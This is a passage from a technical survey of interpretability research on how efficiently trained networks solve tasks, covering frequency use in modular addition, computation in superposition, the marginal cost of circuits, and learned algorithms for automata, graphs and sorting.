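A network with a handful of frequencies has a reasonable margin, but not the largest possible for its weight norm. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) study networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. They prove that, for a prime modulus p and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every solution with the largest possible margin uses a single frequency in each neuron and includes every available frequency. For p = 113, this means that any largest-margin solution with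 at least 448 neurons uses all 56 frequencies.

The theorem uses an unusual norm, which cubes the ordinary norm of each neuron's weights, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. In this kind of network, multiplying all of a neuron's weights by λ multiplies its output by λ³. Splitting one neuron's output among several identical neurons therefore doesn't change the norm, so the solution spreads over frequencies only because that improves the margin.

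Morwani and colleagues trained networks with a small penalty on this norm. The networks approached the predicted margin and used every frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two-layer networks trained on every pair, in which each neuron settles on one frequency and the neurons spread almost evenly over all the frequencies.

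However, the number of frequencies a network learns depends heavily on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about n/2 frequencies, and that networks learn far fewer with either a trainable embedding or another layer. They say they don't know why.

### Weight decay can make a solution larger

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) followed three two-layer transformers long after they had learned addition modulo 53. The method identifies directions in a layer's activity that both vary with the input and affect the logits, and ranks them by importance. It then tests how many of the top-ranked directions are enough for the network to work without the others, and how many must be removed to reduce accuracy to about chance. Schiffman calls the resulting set the core.

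All three networks grokked by about epoch 800. At epoch 900, Schiffman copied each network and turned off weight decay in one of the two versions. Training continued to epoch 20,000.

With weight decay, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of directions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but the number that had to be removed to break it rose sharply. The two numbers already differed at epoch 2,000, when 10 directions were enough on average and 18 had to be removed to break the task. The number of rotational modes, which correspond to the clock's frequencies, approached 26, the maximum for modulus 53. Without weight decay, the core stayed compact and the number of modes stayed stable.

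Removing 50 directions together breaks the task, but that doesn't mean each one is necessary. A network with many duplicate routes will have a large core by this definition because it still works after losing most of them. The count is also unreliable near the top of its range. At most 53 directions can affect the 53 logits under the linear readout that Schiffman describes, yet 30% of the measurements after epoch 7,000 were above 53.

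The comparison between the two versions is more convincing than the exact counts, because both started from the same trained network. Dropout stayed on in both, so the growth can't come from dropout alone. Weight decay evidently not only clears away memorised answers but can also, if continued after the network has found a general solution, spread that solution over more and more modes. Schiffman suggests reducing weight decay soon after a network has learned its task, while the solution is still compact and easier to study.

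The number of frequencies also depends on other aspects of training. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that a modified learning rule made a network trained on addition modulo 31 spread its dependence over more frequencies.

### Why spreading out can save weight

It may seem odd that a penalty on weight should add modes. Schiffman explains it with a short calculation. Let α_f be the strength of the mode with frequency f, and suppose each mode has its own weights, so that the squared weight norm is roughly the sum of the α_f². For modulus 53, let

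ψ_f = 1 − cos(2πf/53)

This is how much a mode of strength 1 favours the right answer over the next number. To keep a margin of δ, the network needs Σα_fψ_f ≥ δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

δ² ≤ (Σα_fψ_f)² ≤ (Σα_f²)(Σψ_f²)

The squared norm is therefore at least δ²/Σψ_f². It reaches this bound when each α_f is proportional to ψ_f. No ψ_f is zero, so the solution with the smallest norm uses every mode.

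The ψ_f² sum to 3 × 53/4 = 39.75 over all 26 modes, so the minimum squared norm is about 0.025δ². The best single mode is f = 26, where ψ is almost 2, and it needs about 0.25δ². Using all the modes thus takes about a tenth of the squared norm needed with the best one alone. This reduction is smaller if the modes share weights and interfere with one another.

This calculation covers only one wrong answer, the next number up. Frequency 26 separates that answer from the right one very well, but it hardly separates the right answer from the number two places away, because 26 × 2 = 52 is almost a full turn. A single mode would need far more weight to separate the right answer from every wrong one, so the advantage of spreading out could be much greater than tenfold.

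The calculation also assumes that a mode's output grows in proportion to its weights. In a network with several layers of weights, output grows faster than that, which can favour concentrating the output in one circuit, as in the earlier example of two circuits. The table extends that example to modulus 113 and gives the squared norm needed for a margin of 1 over every wrong answer, assuming each frequency has its own weights and all frequencies in use are equally strong.

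| Frequencies used | Output grows with the weights | With their square | With their cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 419,000 | 647 | 75 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 0.86 | 2.07 | 2.78 |
| All 56 | 0.018 | 0.99 | 3.80 |

Using one frequency always requires the most weight. Using all 56 requires the least in the first two columns, but in the third, using the five frequencies requires less than using all 56. So even if we measure efficiency only by ordinary weight norm, the most efficient choice depends on how the network turns weights into output.

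This might help to explain McCracken and colleagues' puzzle. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units multiplies two sets of weights, which corresponds to the middle column, and adding an embedding moves it to the last column. But Schiffman's transformers also have embeddings, and they filled in nearly all their modes. The simple model omits dropout, shared weights and the path of training, any of which could change the result.

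Schiffman derives a second prediction from the same idea. If every mode contributes to the margin, a model should grok sooner after memorisation on a task with more equivalent modes. For large enough moduli, the delay should be roughly inversely proportional to the modulus. The delays in transformers trained on moduli from 31 to 101 closely followed the predicted curve.

A larger modulus also provides more training examples, which could have explained the result. To test this, Schiffman kept the modulus at 31 and added examples in two ways, by training on separate copies of the task and by giving each number several names. The delay stayed within about a third of the value predicted for modulus 31. It would have been two to four times shorter if the number of examples had determined it. This supports the idea that redundancy helps training, but it doesn't directly show that the later solutions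 need less weight. Showing that would require comparing the norms of the compact and enlarged networks at equal margins.

### Efficient in which resource?

The compact solution just after grokking is more efficient if efficiency is measured by the number of modes used. Schiffman's calculation shows that the later solution, which uses nearly all the modes, produces the same margin with less weight, so it is more efficient under Varma and colleagues' definition. Both networks add correctly, so calling either one efficient requires specifying which resource is being measured. A finding that training keeps the norm low doesn't imply that it keeps the number of parts low.

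The number of frequencies a network appears to use depends on how researchers describe the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Researchers had earlier found that such networks use all the frequencies, but they had looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition.

Multiplication has a different natural order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before repeating, so every non-zero number is a power of 3. Multiplying 6 by 4 means adding the exponents 3 and 4. That gives 7, which is equivalent to 1 because the powers repeat after six steps, so the answer is 3 to the power 1, or 3. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network's embedding uses only a few frequencies, and the algorithm is again a clock. The number of frequencies a network seems to need can therefore depend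 on how it is described.

Modular addition shows that the solution with the least weight need not be the one with the fewest parts, but one small task can't show how often the two differ. This task is unusually favourable to redundancy, because for a prime modulus every frequency offers an equally good copy of the same computation. Few tasks in ordinary text have such an exact symmetry.

There are some signs of a similar gap in language models. Schiffman looked for cores in six models performing the indirect-object task, at the repeated name and at the end of the sentence. Cores of 6 to 51 dimensions were enough to perform the task, and flipping them reversed the answer, but a core whose removal also disrupted the task needed 16 to 143 dimensions. Schiffman suggests the gap may reflect the same kind of growth. It could equally come from backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, which may have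 nothing to do with saving weight.

Language models may not use the toy algorithm even where it would fit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama handles cyclic concepts such as hours with base-10 addition. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons involved represent the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, whereas a clock like the one Nanda and colleagues describe would repeat every 24 hours. A model that already adds ordinary numbers can reuse its method for doing so. A separate 24-hour circle might save steps on this question but add to the model's total number of parts.

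## How many computations can share a few neurons

A language model that adds hours with its ordinary addition neurons uses the same neurons for two related tasks. Networks can also share neurons between unrelated computations, as long as few of those computations are needed at the same time. A circuit may then involve many neurons while using very little of the layer's capacity.

### Three features in two dimensions

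A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used small ReLU networks to study superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Superposition depends on the features being sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, set the arrows 120° apart, and store the sum of the active features' arrows. To read a feature, it measures how far the sum extends along that feature's arrow and replaces negative values with zero.

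- With one feature active, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The readings are then 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.
- With two active, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features come out at half strength.
- With all three active, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

These errors come from interference between the features. The network could avoid interference by storing two features exactly and always outputting 0 for the third. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error of that option is p, compared with 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the shared arrangement. At p = 0.1, sharing cuts the error about sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.0165. At p = 0.5, sharing raises it from 0.5 to 0.5625.

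### From storing features to computing with them

The arrows only store features, whereas computation in superposition means calculating more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies this with the "universal AND" task. The network receives m inputs that are each 0 or 1, and must compute for every pair whether both are 1. A single neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, so this method would need 4,950 neurons.

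Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. The neuron adds them up and subtracts 1, so it is active whenever at least two of them are. To read off the AND of a pair, they average all the neurons connected to both inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and each connects to each of the 100 inputs with probability 0.1. Any two inputs then share about ten neurons. If only inputs 1 and 2 are active, the readings are as follows:

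- For 1 AND 2, all ten shared neurons output 1, so the average is 1.
- For 1 AND 3, about one of the ten shared neurons also connects to input 2 and outputs 1. The average is about 0.1 when it should be 0.
- For 3 AND 4, a neuron has to connect to all four inputs to cause an error, so the average is only about 0.01.

The error also varies by chance. If a pair shares exactly ten neurons, about 7% of readings like the second one will be 0.3 or higher. More active inputs cause more interference. With ten active inputs, including input 1 but not input 3, the reading for 1 AND 3 averages about 0.9, which looks much like a true AND.

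### How few neurons are enough

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for m inputs of which a fixed number are active, a constant times log⁸(m)/ε² neurons are enough to bring every reading within ε of the right answer. For very large m, this is far fewer than one neuron per pair of inputs. But if the constant were 1 and the permitted error 0.1, the construction would save neurons only above roughly 400,000 inputs. The bound is probably loose, but we can conclude little about small networks from it.

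This theorem also assumes that every input arrives separately. If the inputs are already in superposition, the construction in the corresponding theorem needs about √m/ε² neurons. In a deep network, errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add an error-correcting layer for each computing layer. This takes about m^(2/3) neurons per layer and doubles the number of sequential steps.

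They also prove that a suitable weighted sum can already read off each of the ANDs from a wide enough layer with random weights. Being able to read an AND from a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a different task, in which the network computes a particular list of m′ ANDs and keeps both inputs and outputs in superposition. The paper derives a lower limit on the network's size by counting the possible lists, since the parameters have to specify which one the network computes. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 18.9 bits and specifying a list of 1,000 takes about 18,900. At eight bits per weight, that is nearly 2,370 weights. A square layer of n neurons has n² weights, so a single layer would need at least 49 neurons.

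In general, the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. With a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network therefore needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons. This lower bound doesn't depend on the activation function, and it has the same form for networks that err on a limited share of inputs. Merely storing the same number of features can take as few as about log m′ neurons, far fewer than computing requires.

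Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes the ANDs without error using about √m′ × log m′ neurons, close to the lower limit. It requires very sparse inputs. With v active inputs, the number of neurons includes a factor of v × 2ᵛ, which is 1,280 times as large with ten active inputs as with two.

The much smaller number of neurons in Hänni and colleagues' first theorem doesn't contradict this limit. Adler and Shavit explain that the network in that theorem represents its inputs and outputs separately and puts only the neurons between them in superposition. The weights that read off the ANDs can hold a lot of information without adding to the number of neurons.

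Adler and Shavit's construction assigns each AND a random set of neurons, called its output channel, and routes the AND's two inputs to it. This works best when each input is used in only a few ANDs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports such overlapping channels in small networks trained by gradient descent.

### The dense solution that training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the universal AND task, usually with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron in the trained networks had a sizeable weight on every input, whereas the connections in Hänni and colleagues' construction are sparse and random. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically with about three quarters of the weights near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25.

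For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups. Group A has the positive weight on both inputs, B1 only on the first, B2 only on the second, and C on neither. Newgas illustrates how this gives an AND by setting the added constant to 0.05 and leaving out the other inputs:

| Active inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
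| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but averaging over the many neurons in a group reduces this noise. A different weighted sum of the same four groups gives XOR or any other function of the two inputs.

Every neuron contributed to every AND, even in a network with 4,950 neurons, which could have used a separate neuron for each AND and made no errors. With ten or more active inputs, the solutions began to fail, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which isn't an AND.

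Newgas argues that the dense circuit is more accurate than the sparse one when few inputs are active, because it averages over more neurons. By a rough calculation, the variance of its error is proportional to s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d is the number of neurons. The variance for the sparse circuit falls only as 1/√d.

This explanation fits very large networks better than the ones Newgas trained. At the sizes used in the main experiment, the same approximate formulas give the dense circuit about 3.5 times the variance of a sparse one with connection probability 0.1. Weight decay, which Newgas also mentions, may be the better explanation, since it favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

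The particular weights may not matter much either. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the read-off weights, a similar pattern emerged. The two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor.

Training can also produce alternatives to superposition. *Computation in Superposition* examined a network that memorises pairs of names and found that it relied partly on superposition and partly on a different strategy. A handcrafted version of the other strategy needs only two neurons, however many pairs there are.

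One way to do this is to give both names in a pair the same number and compute ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), which are both zero only if the names match. For 1,000 pairs, the weights have to distinguish 1,000 values, which takes about ten bits each. The network saves neurons by using more precise weights. Adler and Shavit's limit on neurons assumes a fixed number of bits per weight, which rules this out, but their limit on total bits still applies.

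### A disputed example with 50 neurons

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Each input x is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. The network has to output x + ReLU(x) for every input, and a residual connection carries x past the neurons, so the neurons only need to compute ReLU(x).

The obvious solution is to compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the other 50. An ignored function has a mean squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had an average error of about 0.06 and handled all the inputs in much the same way, as if the functions were sharing its neurons.

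*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to the residual connection. The model embeds its inputs as random directions that overlap slightly, so a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. The advantage grew with this leakage and disappeared when the researchers removed it.

A plausible reason is that the leakage makes some combinations of inputs matter more than others. Fifty neurons can then handle the most important ones, and ignoring the rest does less harm than it would if all mattered equally. The trained neurons did concentrate on about 50 combinations. Newgas's network has no residual connection, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

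In 2026, other researchers got a similar network to share its neurons by removing the residual connection and training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose the network can either ignore half of the functions, with an error of 1 on each of those and none on the rest, or share its neurons and make an error of 0.8 on every function. Ignoring half gives the lower average squared error (0.5 against 0.64), but sharing gives the lower average fourth power (about 0.41 against 0.5).

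When trained on the fourth power of the error, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, using a distinctive set of five to seven neurons for each. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other function in every case they tried. The same network computed only half of the functions when it was trained on squared error. Whether neurons are shared therefore depends on which errors training penalises, as well as on how sparse the inputs are.

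### How few dimensions a task can occupy

Schiffman looked for the smallest part of a layer's activity that a trained model needs for one task, using the same method that revealed the growing cores in modular addition.

For one task, Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional hidden states to predict a sequence with four states. At each step, the sequence stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next, so the best possible accuracy is 0.75. In each transformer, keeping only three dimensions left the accuracy at 0.748, while removing those three reduced it to between 0.237 and 0.261, about chance (0.25). Removing three random dimensions had no effect.

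The three networks placed these dimensions in almost perpendicular parts of the space, but the dimensions carried nearly the same information. A linear rule fitted to the step-to-step changes in activity also closely recovered the numbers that characterise the sequence's real dynamics.

Three dimensions are enough for these networks, but the task could be done with two. The four states could sit at the corners of a square, with the output weights rotated so that the current state gets the highest logit, the next state a slightly lower one, and the other two much lower ones. Moving the corners farther out makes the predictions nearly exact, so this solution saves a dimension by using larger activity or larger weights.

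Schiffman found an even smaller core for subject–verb agreement in six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Schiffman scored each model by the probability that it prefers plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so chance is 0.5. In a late layer of each model, keeping only one direction gave a score of at least 0.91, and removing it gave at most 0.25.

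Flipping the direction reversed the model's choice. After "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Flipping it during longer passages also produced agreement errors in verbs that Schiffman hadn't used to find the direction.

The result occupies only a single direction, but this doesn't show how much computation is needed to produce it. Earlier layers still have to identify the subject, and the direction had little effect when Schiffman looked for it there. Removing the direction also pushed the score well below chance, so the remaining activity must still carry information related to the choice. That information might come from other nouns in the sentence, such as "cabinets".

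### What a circuit costs the rest of the network

The network trained on the fourth power of the error computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, or half a neuron per function. The circuit for one function has about six neurons, so it looks six times larger than necessary when studied alone, because a single neuron can compute a ReLU exactly. Newgas's network is more extreme. All 1,000 neurons contribute to each AND, but the network computes about five ANDs per neuron.

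The better measure is a behaviour's **marginal cost**, which is how much the rest of the network would gain if it no longer had to produce that behaviour. Let R(n) be the lowest loss on everything else that a network with n neurons can achieve without the behaviour, and let R_b(n) be the lowest it can achieve while also producing the behaviour at a given level of performance. The marginal cost is then

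R_b(n) − R(n)

It can also be stated in neurons, as the largest k for which R(n − k) ≤ R_b(n). This is the number of neurons that could be removed along with the behaviour without making the network worse at anything else.

In Adler and Shavit's construction, adding one more AND takes fewer neurons than the average AND does. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of neurons grows as the square root of the number of ANDs. If 1,000 neurons compute 10,000 ANDs, the average is 0.1 neurons per AND, but one more AND needs only 0.05. The number of weights grows in proportion to the number of ANDs, so each additional AND needs the same number of weights as the average.

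In Newgas's network, dropping one AND would probably free almost no neurons, because the other 4,949 ANDs use the same ones. But it would free the weights that read out its result, up to 1,000. So how much the same behaviour adds to the network's size depends on whether we count neurons or weights.

Removing shared neurons makes other behaviours worse, which shows how much those behaviours depend on the neurons. But ablation doesn't measure how much they would improve if one computation stopped using the neurons, because the network needs more training before it can put the freed capacity to other uses.

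The most direct experiment would be to train networks of several sizes with and without the behaviour, then compare their losses on everything else. This is feasible for small tasks. Newgas has already plotted loss against the number of neurons for the full set of ANDs, and repeating this with some inputs or outputs left out would supply the comparison.

For a large model, it would take less compute to continue training two copies, only one of which still has to produce the behaviour, and compare how much they improve at everything else. This might underestimate how much the behaviour limits the model's other abilities, because further training may not reorganise a mechanism that is already in place.

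Circuit researchers rarely make such measurements, partly because they usually study finished models and one behaviour has a very small effect on a large model's total loss. Suppose that the loss varies by 0.005 between random seeds and that dropping the behaviour lowers it by 0.0001. Researchers would need about 5,000 runs with the behaviour and 5,000 without it just to make the standard error of the difference as small as the effect.

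Removing one behaviour from a language model's task is also hard. Subject–verb agreement occurs throughout ordinary text, and learning it probably helps a model keep track of what a sentence is about. A model trained without it might do worse on other text. The estimate of how much of the network's capacity agreement uses would then be negative, even though agreement does use some.

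## Learned solutions compared with the best known algorithms

For some tasks, computer scientists already know very good algorithms, which provide a standard for judging what a network has learned. Textbooks usually rank algorithms by their total number of operations, assuming that a machine performs one at a time. A transformer performs a huge number of operations at once, but its number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. A learned solution can therefore take fewer sequential steps than the textbook algorithm while performing many more operations.

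### Shortcuts through step-by-step computations

Many algorithms read their input one item at a time and update a small memory. The simplest model of this is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. Parity needs two states, even and odd, and each 1 in the input switches between them. A recurrent network can run any automaton with one step per input. A transformer that copied this method would need 100 layers for 100 inputs.

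Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate an automaton with far fewer layers than the input has symbols. They call a solution a **shortcut** if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. Their general method combines the inputs before working out the automaton's state.

Suppose a counter moves left or right along three squares and stays where it is if a move would take it past the end. A move to the right is the table 1→2, 2→3, 3→3, and a move to the left is 1→1, 2→1, 3→2. To process "right, right, left, right", the network first combines the moves in pairs. Two moves to the right give 1→3, 2→3, 3→3, and left followed by right gives 1→2, 2→2, 3→3. It then combines these two tables, which puts the counter on square 3 wherever it began. This takes two rounds, while following the moves one by one takes four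 steps.

Each round doubles the number of moves that a table covers, so 7 rounds are enough for 100 moves and 14 for 10,000. Using fewer steps requires a wider network, because it has to handle whole tables instead of single states. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the number of neurons per layer grows with the square of the number of states. The total work also rises. To give the counter's position after each of 100 moves, a simple doubling scheme joins tables 573 times and looks up three squares each time, which makes 1,719 lookups, compared with 100 for the step-by-step method.

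Some automata need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. For example, one layer can compute parity by using attention to add up the ones. Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed depth is enough for a large class of automata that break down into counters and simple memories, though in the general construction the width grows at least exponentially with the number of states. If a widely held conjecture about circuits is true, a fixed depth and a reasonable width are not enough for the remaining automata, such as one that tracks the order of five objects as they are shuffled.

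Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs, to see whether training finds shortcuts. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they can't have memorised the task. However, training was unstable. Liu and colleagues also don't claim that the networks use the constructions in the paper's proofs.

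The shortcuts were less robust than the slower solution. On parity, accuracy fell when the share of ones in the test sequences differed from the share in training. A network that counts would behave this way, because it has to learn which totals are odd. Only about one in 1,000 random 100-bit sequences has more than 65 ones, so training includes few examples of such totals. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate on both tests, since it only has to switch between two states.

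Liu and colleagues also got transformers to generalise by training them to write out the intermediate states and pay most attention to recent ones. But a transformer that writes out every state takes one step per input, so it no longer saves steps.

### Graph connectivity

Two nodes of a graph are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other. The standard algorithm for checking this starts at one node, visits its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. It checks each edge at most twice, but the number of sequential steps grows with the distance between the nodes.

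*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that each layer of a simplified transformer can triple the distance over which it detects connections between nodes. Suppose each node has a list of all the nodes within distance r. Attention can add node v's list to node u's whenever the two lists overlap, which can happen when u and v are up to 2r apart. Since v's list extends another r, u's list can then cover distances up to 3r. Two layers therefore cover distances up to 9, and three layers cover distances up to 27.

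Ye and colleagues also prove that this limit is exact when the weights are non-negative. Any such network with L layers fails on some graph with a longest distance of 3ᴸ + 1.

This method amounts to multiplying the table of edges by itself. Doing this once for 24 nodes takes 13,824 multiplications of individual numbers by the schoolbook method, while the standard search of a graph with 24 nodes and 40 edges makes at most 80 edge checks. The transformer's algorithm needs far fewer sequential steps than the standard search but much more total arithmetic.

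Training doesn't always produce an efficient algorithm. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, and the models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, they almost never got the whole graph right. The longest distance in these chains is 9, so two layers should have been enough.

In the simplified model, the weights split into two parts. One passes information along edges and carries out the algorithm. The other predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many edges, regardless of where those edges lead. This heuristic works well on typical random graphs but fails on graphs made of two dense clusters with no edge between them.

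Training on graphs with distances beyond the model's reach favours the heuristic, because the algorithm can't find those connections and the heuristic often guesses them correctly. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs from the training data, the ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the chains. Including a small share of them did little harm. Training a one-layer model only on graphs well within its reach also led to poor results on larger distances.

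The model learned the heuristic here because it lowered the loss on examples that the algorithm couldn't solve with the available layers. This isn't evidence that the heuristic needs less weight or fewer neurons than the algorithm. On graphs that the algorithm can solve with those layers, it fits just as well as the heuristic, and training favours it, partly because the heuristic's false positives on disconnected graphs raise the loss.

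### Searching for a path

Finding a path takes more work than deciding whether one exists. Depth-first search follows one branch at a time, backing up to try another when it hits a dead end, until it reaches the target. It keeps track of the nodes it has visited. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies transformers that carry out this algorithm by writing one move at a time.

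The prompt lists every edge as a source followed by a target. With one layer, the model can find the places where the current node appears as a source, but those places don't yet contain the targets. Two layers are enough because the first copies each source to the position of its target, and the second uses the source to look up the target.

Ma and Sojoudi multiply the number of attention heads by the width and the bits of precision to get the amount of information that a layer can deliver to one position. On dense graphs with N nodes, they prove that one layer needs an amount that grows at least as fast as N², while two layers need only about N log N. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is a million compared with about ten thousand. They stress that the two-layer version saves no parameters or running time, since both versions use matrices with about N² entries.

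Further layers let the model look ahead before each move. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check whether the target lies within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps. The range is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. A longer range doesn't guarantee a shorter search, because the check doesn't help while the target is out of range and doesn't pick the shortest route when it is in range.

The two-layer solution uses the textbook algorithm but performs many more operations than a textbook program. A program can store each node's neighbours separately and check each edge once, while the transformer must attend to the whole list of edges before every move. On a graph with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges, a full search can take 198 moves, so the transformer can make 198,000 edge lookups.

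Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find this solution, but under favourable conditions. They fix the first layer in advance, train only part of the second and choose the training examples carefully.

### Two ways to sort a list

Merge sort, a standard fast algorithm, sorts 16 numbers with at most 49 comparisons. A transformer that writes out the sorted list one number at a time works more like selection sort, which searches the whole list for each next number. One attention head computes at least 256 scores to produce 16 outputs. Programmers avoid selection sort for long lists, but a transformer's attention computes those scores whichever sorting method it learns, so a more efficient order of comparisons wouldn't reduce its computation.

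Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. The models sorted random lists of this length perfectly. With the second attention layer removed, some models still sorted perfectly, but others failed on almost every list. The researchers call the first kind single-stage and the second two-stage.

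The single-stage solution uses fewer sequential attention steps, but it doesn't work on much longer lists, which the two-stage solution sorts almost perfectly. Longer lists are harder because their numbers are closer together. If a list has 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 256, the chance that the next integer after a given number is also in the list is about 6%. That chance rises to about 50% with 128 numbers and 100% with all 256.

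Single-stage models can't reliably tell such close numbers apart. They fail on runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists, but random lists of 16 almost never contain such runs, so the measured accuracy is still perfect. At 16 numbers, their attention gives noticeable weight to about 3.6 candidates for the next number, compared with 1.5 in two-stage models. At 128 numbers, the figures for the first attention layer are 8.7 in single-stage models and 3.1 in two-stage models.

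In two-stage models, the first layer mostly handles numbers that are close together and the second handles larger gaps. The first layer also seems to give the second a rough upper limit for the next number, so the second has fewer candidates to compare. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to a chosen number. The second layer then usually attended to a number between the current one and the chosen one.

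On random lists of 16, the single-stage solution performs as well as the other with one fewer attention layer, so it is more efficient. If the model also has to sort consecutive numbers, the two solutions no longer perform equally well, so the layer count alone doesn't settle which is more efficient.

Training also seems unlikely to have selected either solution because it needed fewer layers. When both layers' initial weights were the same size, 26% of the models became two-stage. Making the second layer's initial weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero. All the models became two-stage when each number had a 32-dimensional embedding, but none did with 80 dimensions, perhaps because a wider first layer can separate the numbers on its own.

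Using the second layer doesn't always help with longer inputs. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage models did better on longer lists. The two-stage models had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow.

### Short programs inside trained transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) compares trained models with known algorithms by turning the models into programs. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer. They include selecting positions in the input, averaging what those positions contain, and applying a function at each position. Huang and colleagues first translate a whole transformer into a RASP program, then remove some lines and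 simplify others while checking that the program still gives the model's answers.

The full translation of a model into a program can be very long. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model became 56 lines and a four-layer model became 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs, which average the characters over the input and choose the one with the largest share. This method is about as direct as any known algorithm for the task, and it takes one step of attention regardless of the string's length.

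The researchers trained small models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Models for eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks generalised to the longer inputs, and the researchers could decompile all eight into short programs, but none of the other three. Models for 14 of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) also generalised. Decompilation produced programs for nine of those 14 and for none of the three that didn't generalise.

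A program counted as a success if it agreed with the model on at least 90% of inputs, so it could miss some of what the model does. Failure is also weak evidence that a model has no simple algorithm. For example, one of the models for balanced brackets failed at the stage where the method replaces the rescaling between layers with a fixed linear step.

Huang and colleagues found that models trained on nested brackets learned to count them, but not always in the simplest way. For brackets nested up to four deep, the program counts opening and closing brackets and allows the string to end only if the counts match. For depths of two and 12, the models also counted, but they gave the two kinds of bracket different weights, which made the later calculation more complicated.

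Huang and colleagues' sorting program uses one attention step that favours the smallest number larger than the current one, then picks the strongest candidate. This looks like Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage solution, but it came from a model that generalised to longer lists. The training data may explain the difference. Gatmiry and colleagues trained on a single length, while Huang and colleagues used a range of lengths and kept the model that generalised best among several designs. A single-stage solution may be good enough if training includes lists with enough close numbers.

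Line counts can make these programs look simpler than they are, because one line may contain a large matrix of learned numbers or a function that the researchers could describe only by looking at examples. The counts are better evidence of how many separate operations a program uses than of how much information is needed to specify them.

### How a language model might add 47 and 38

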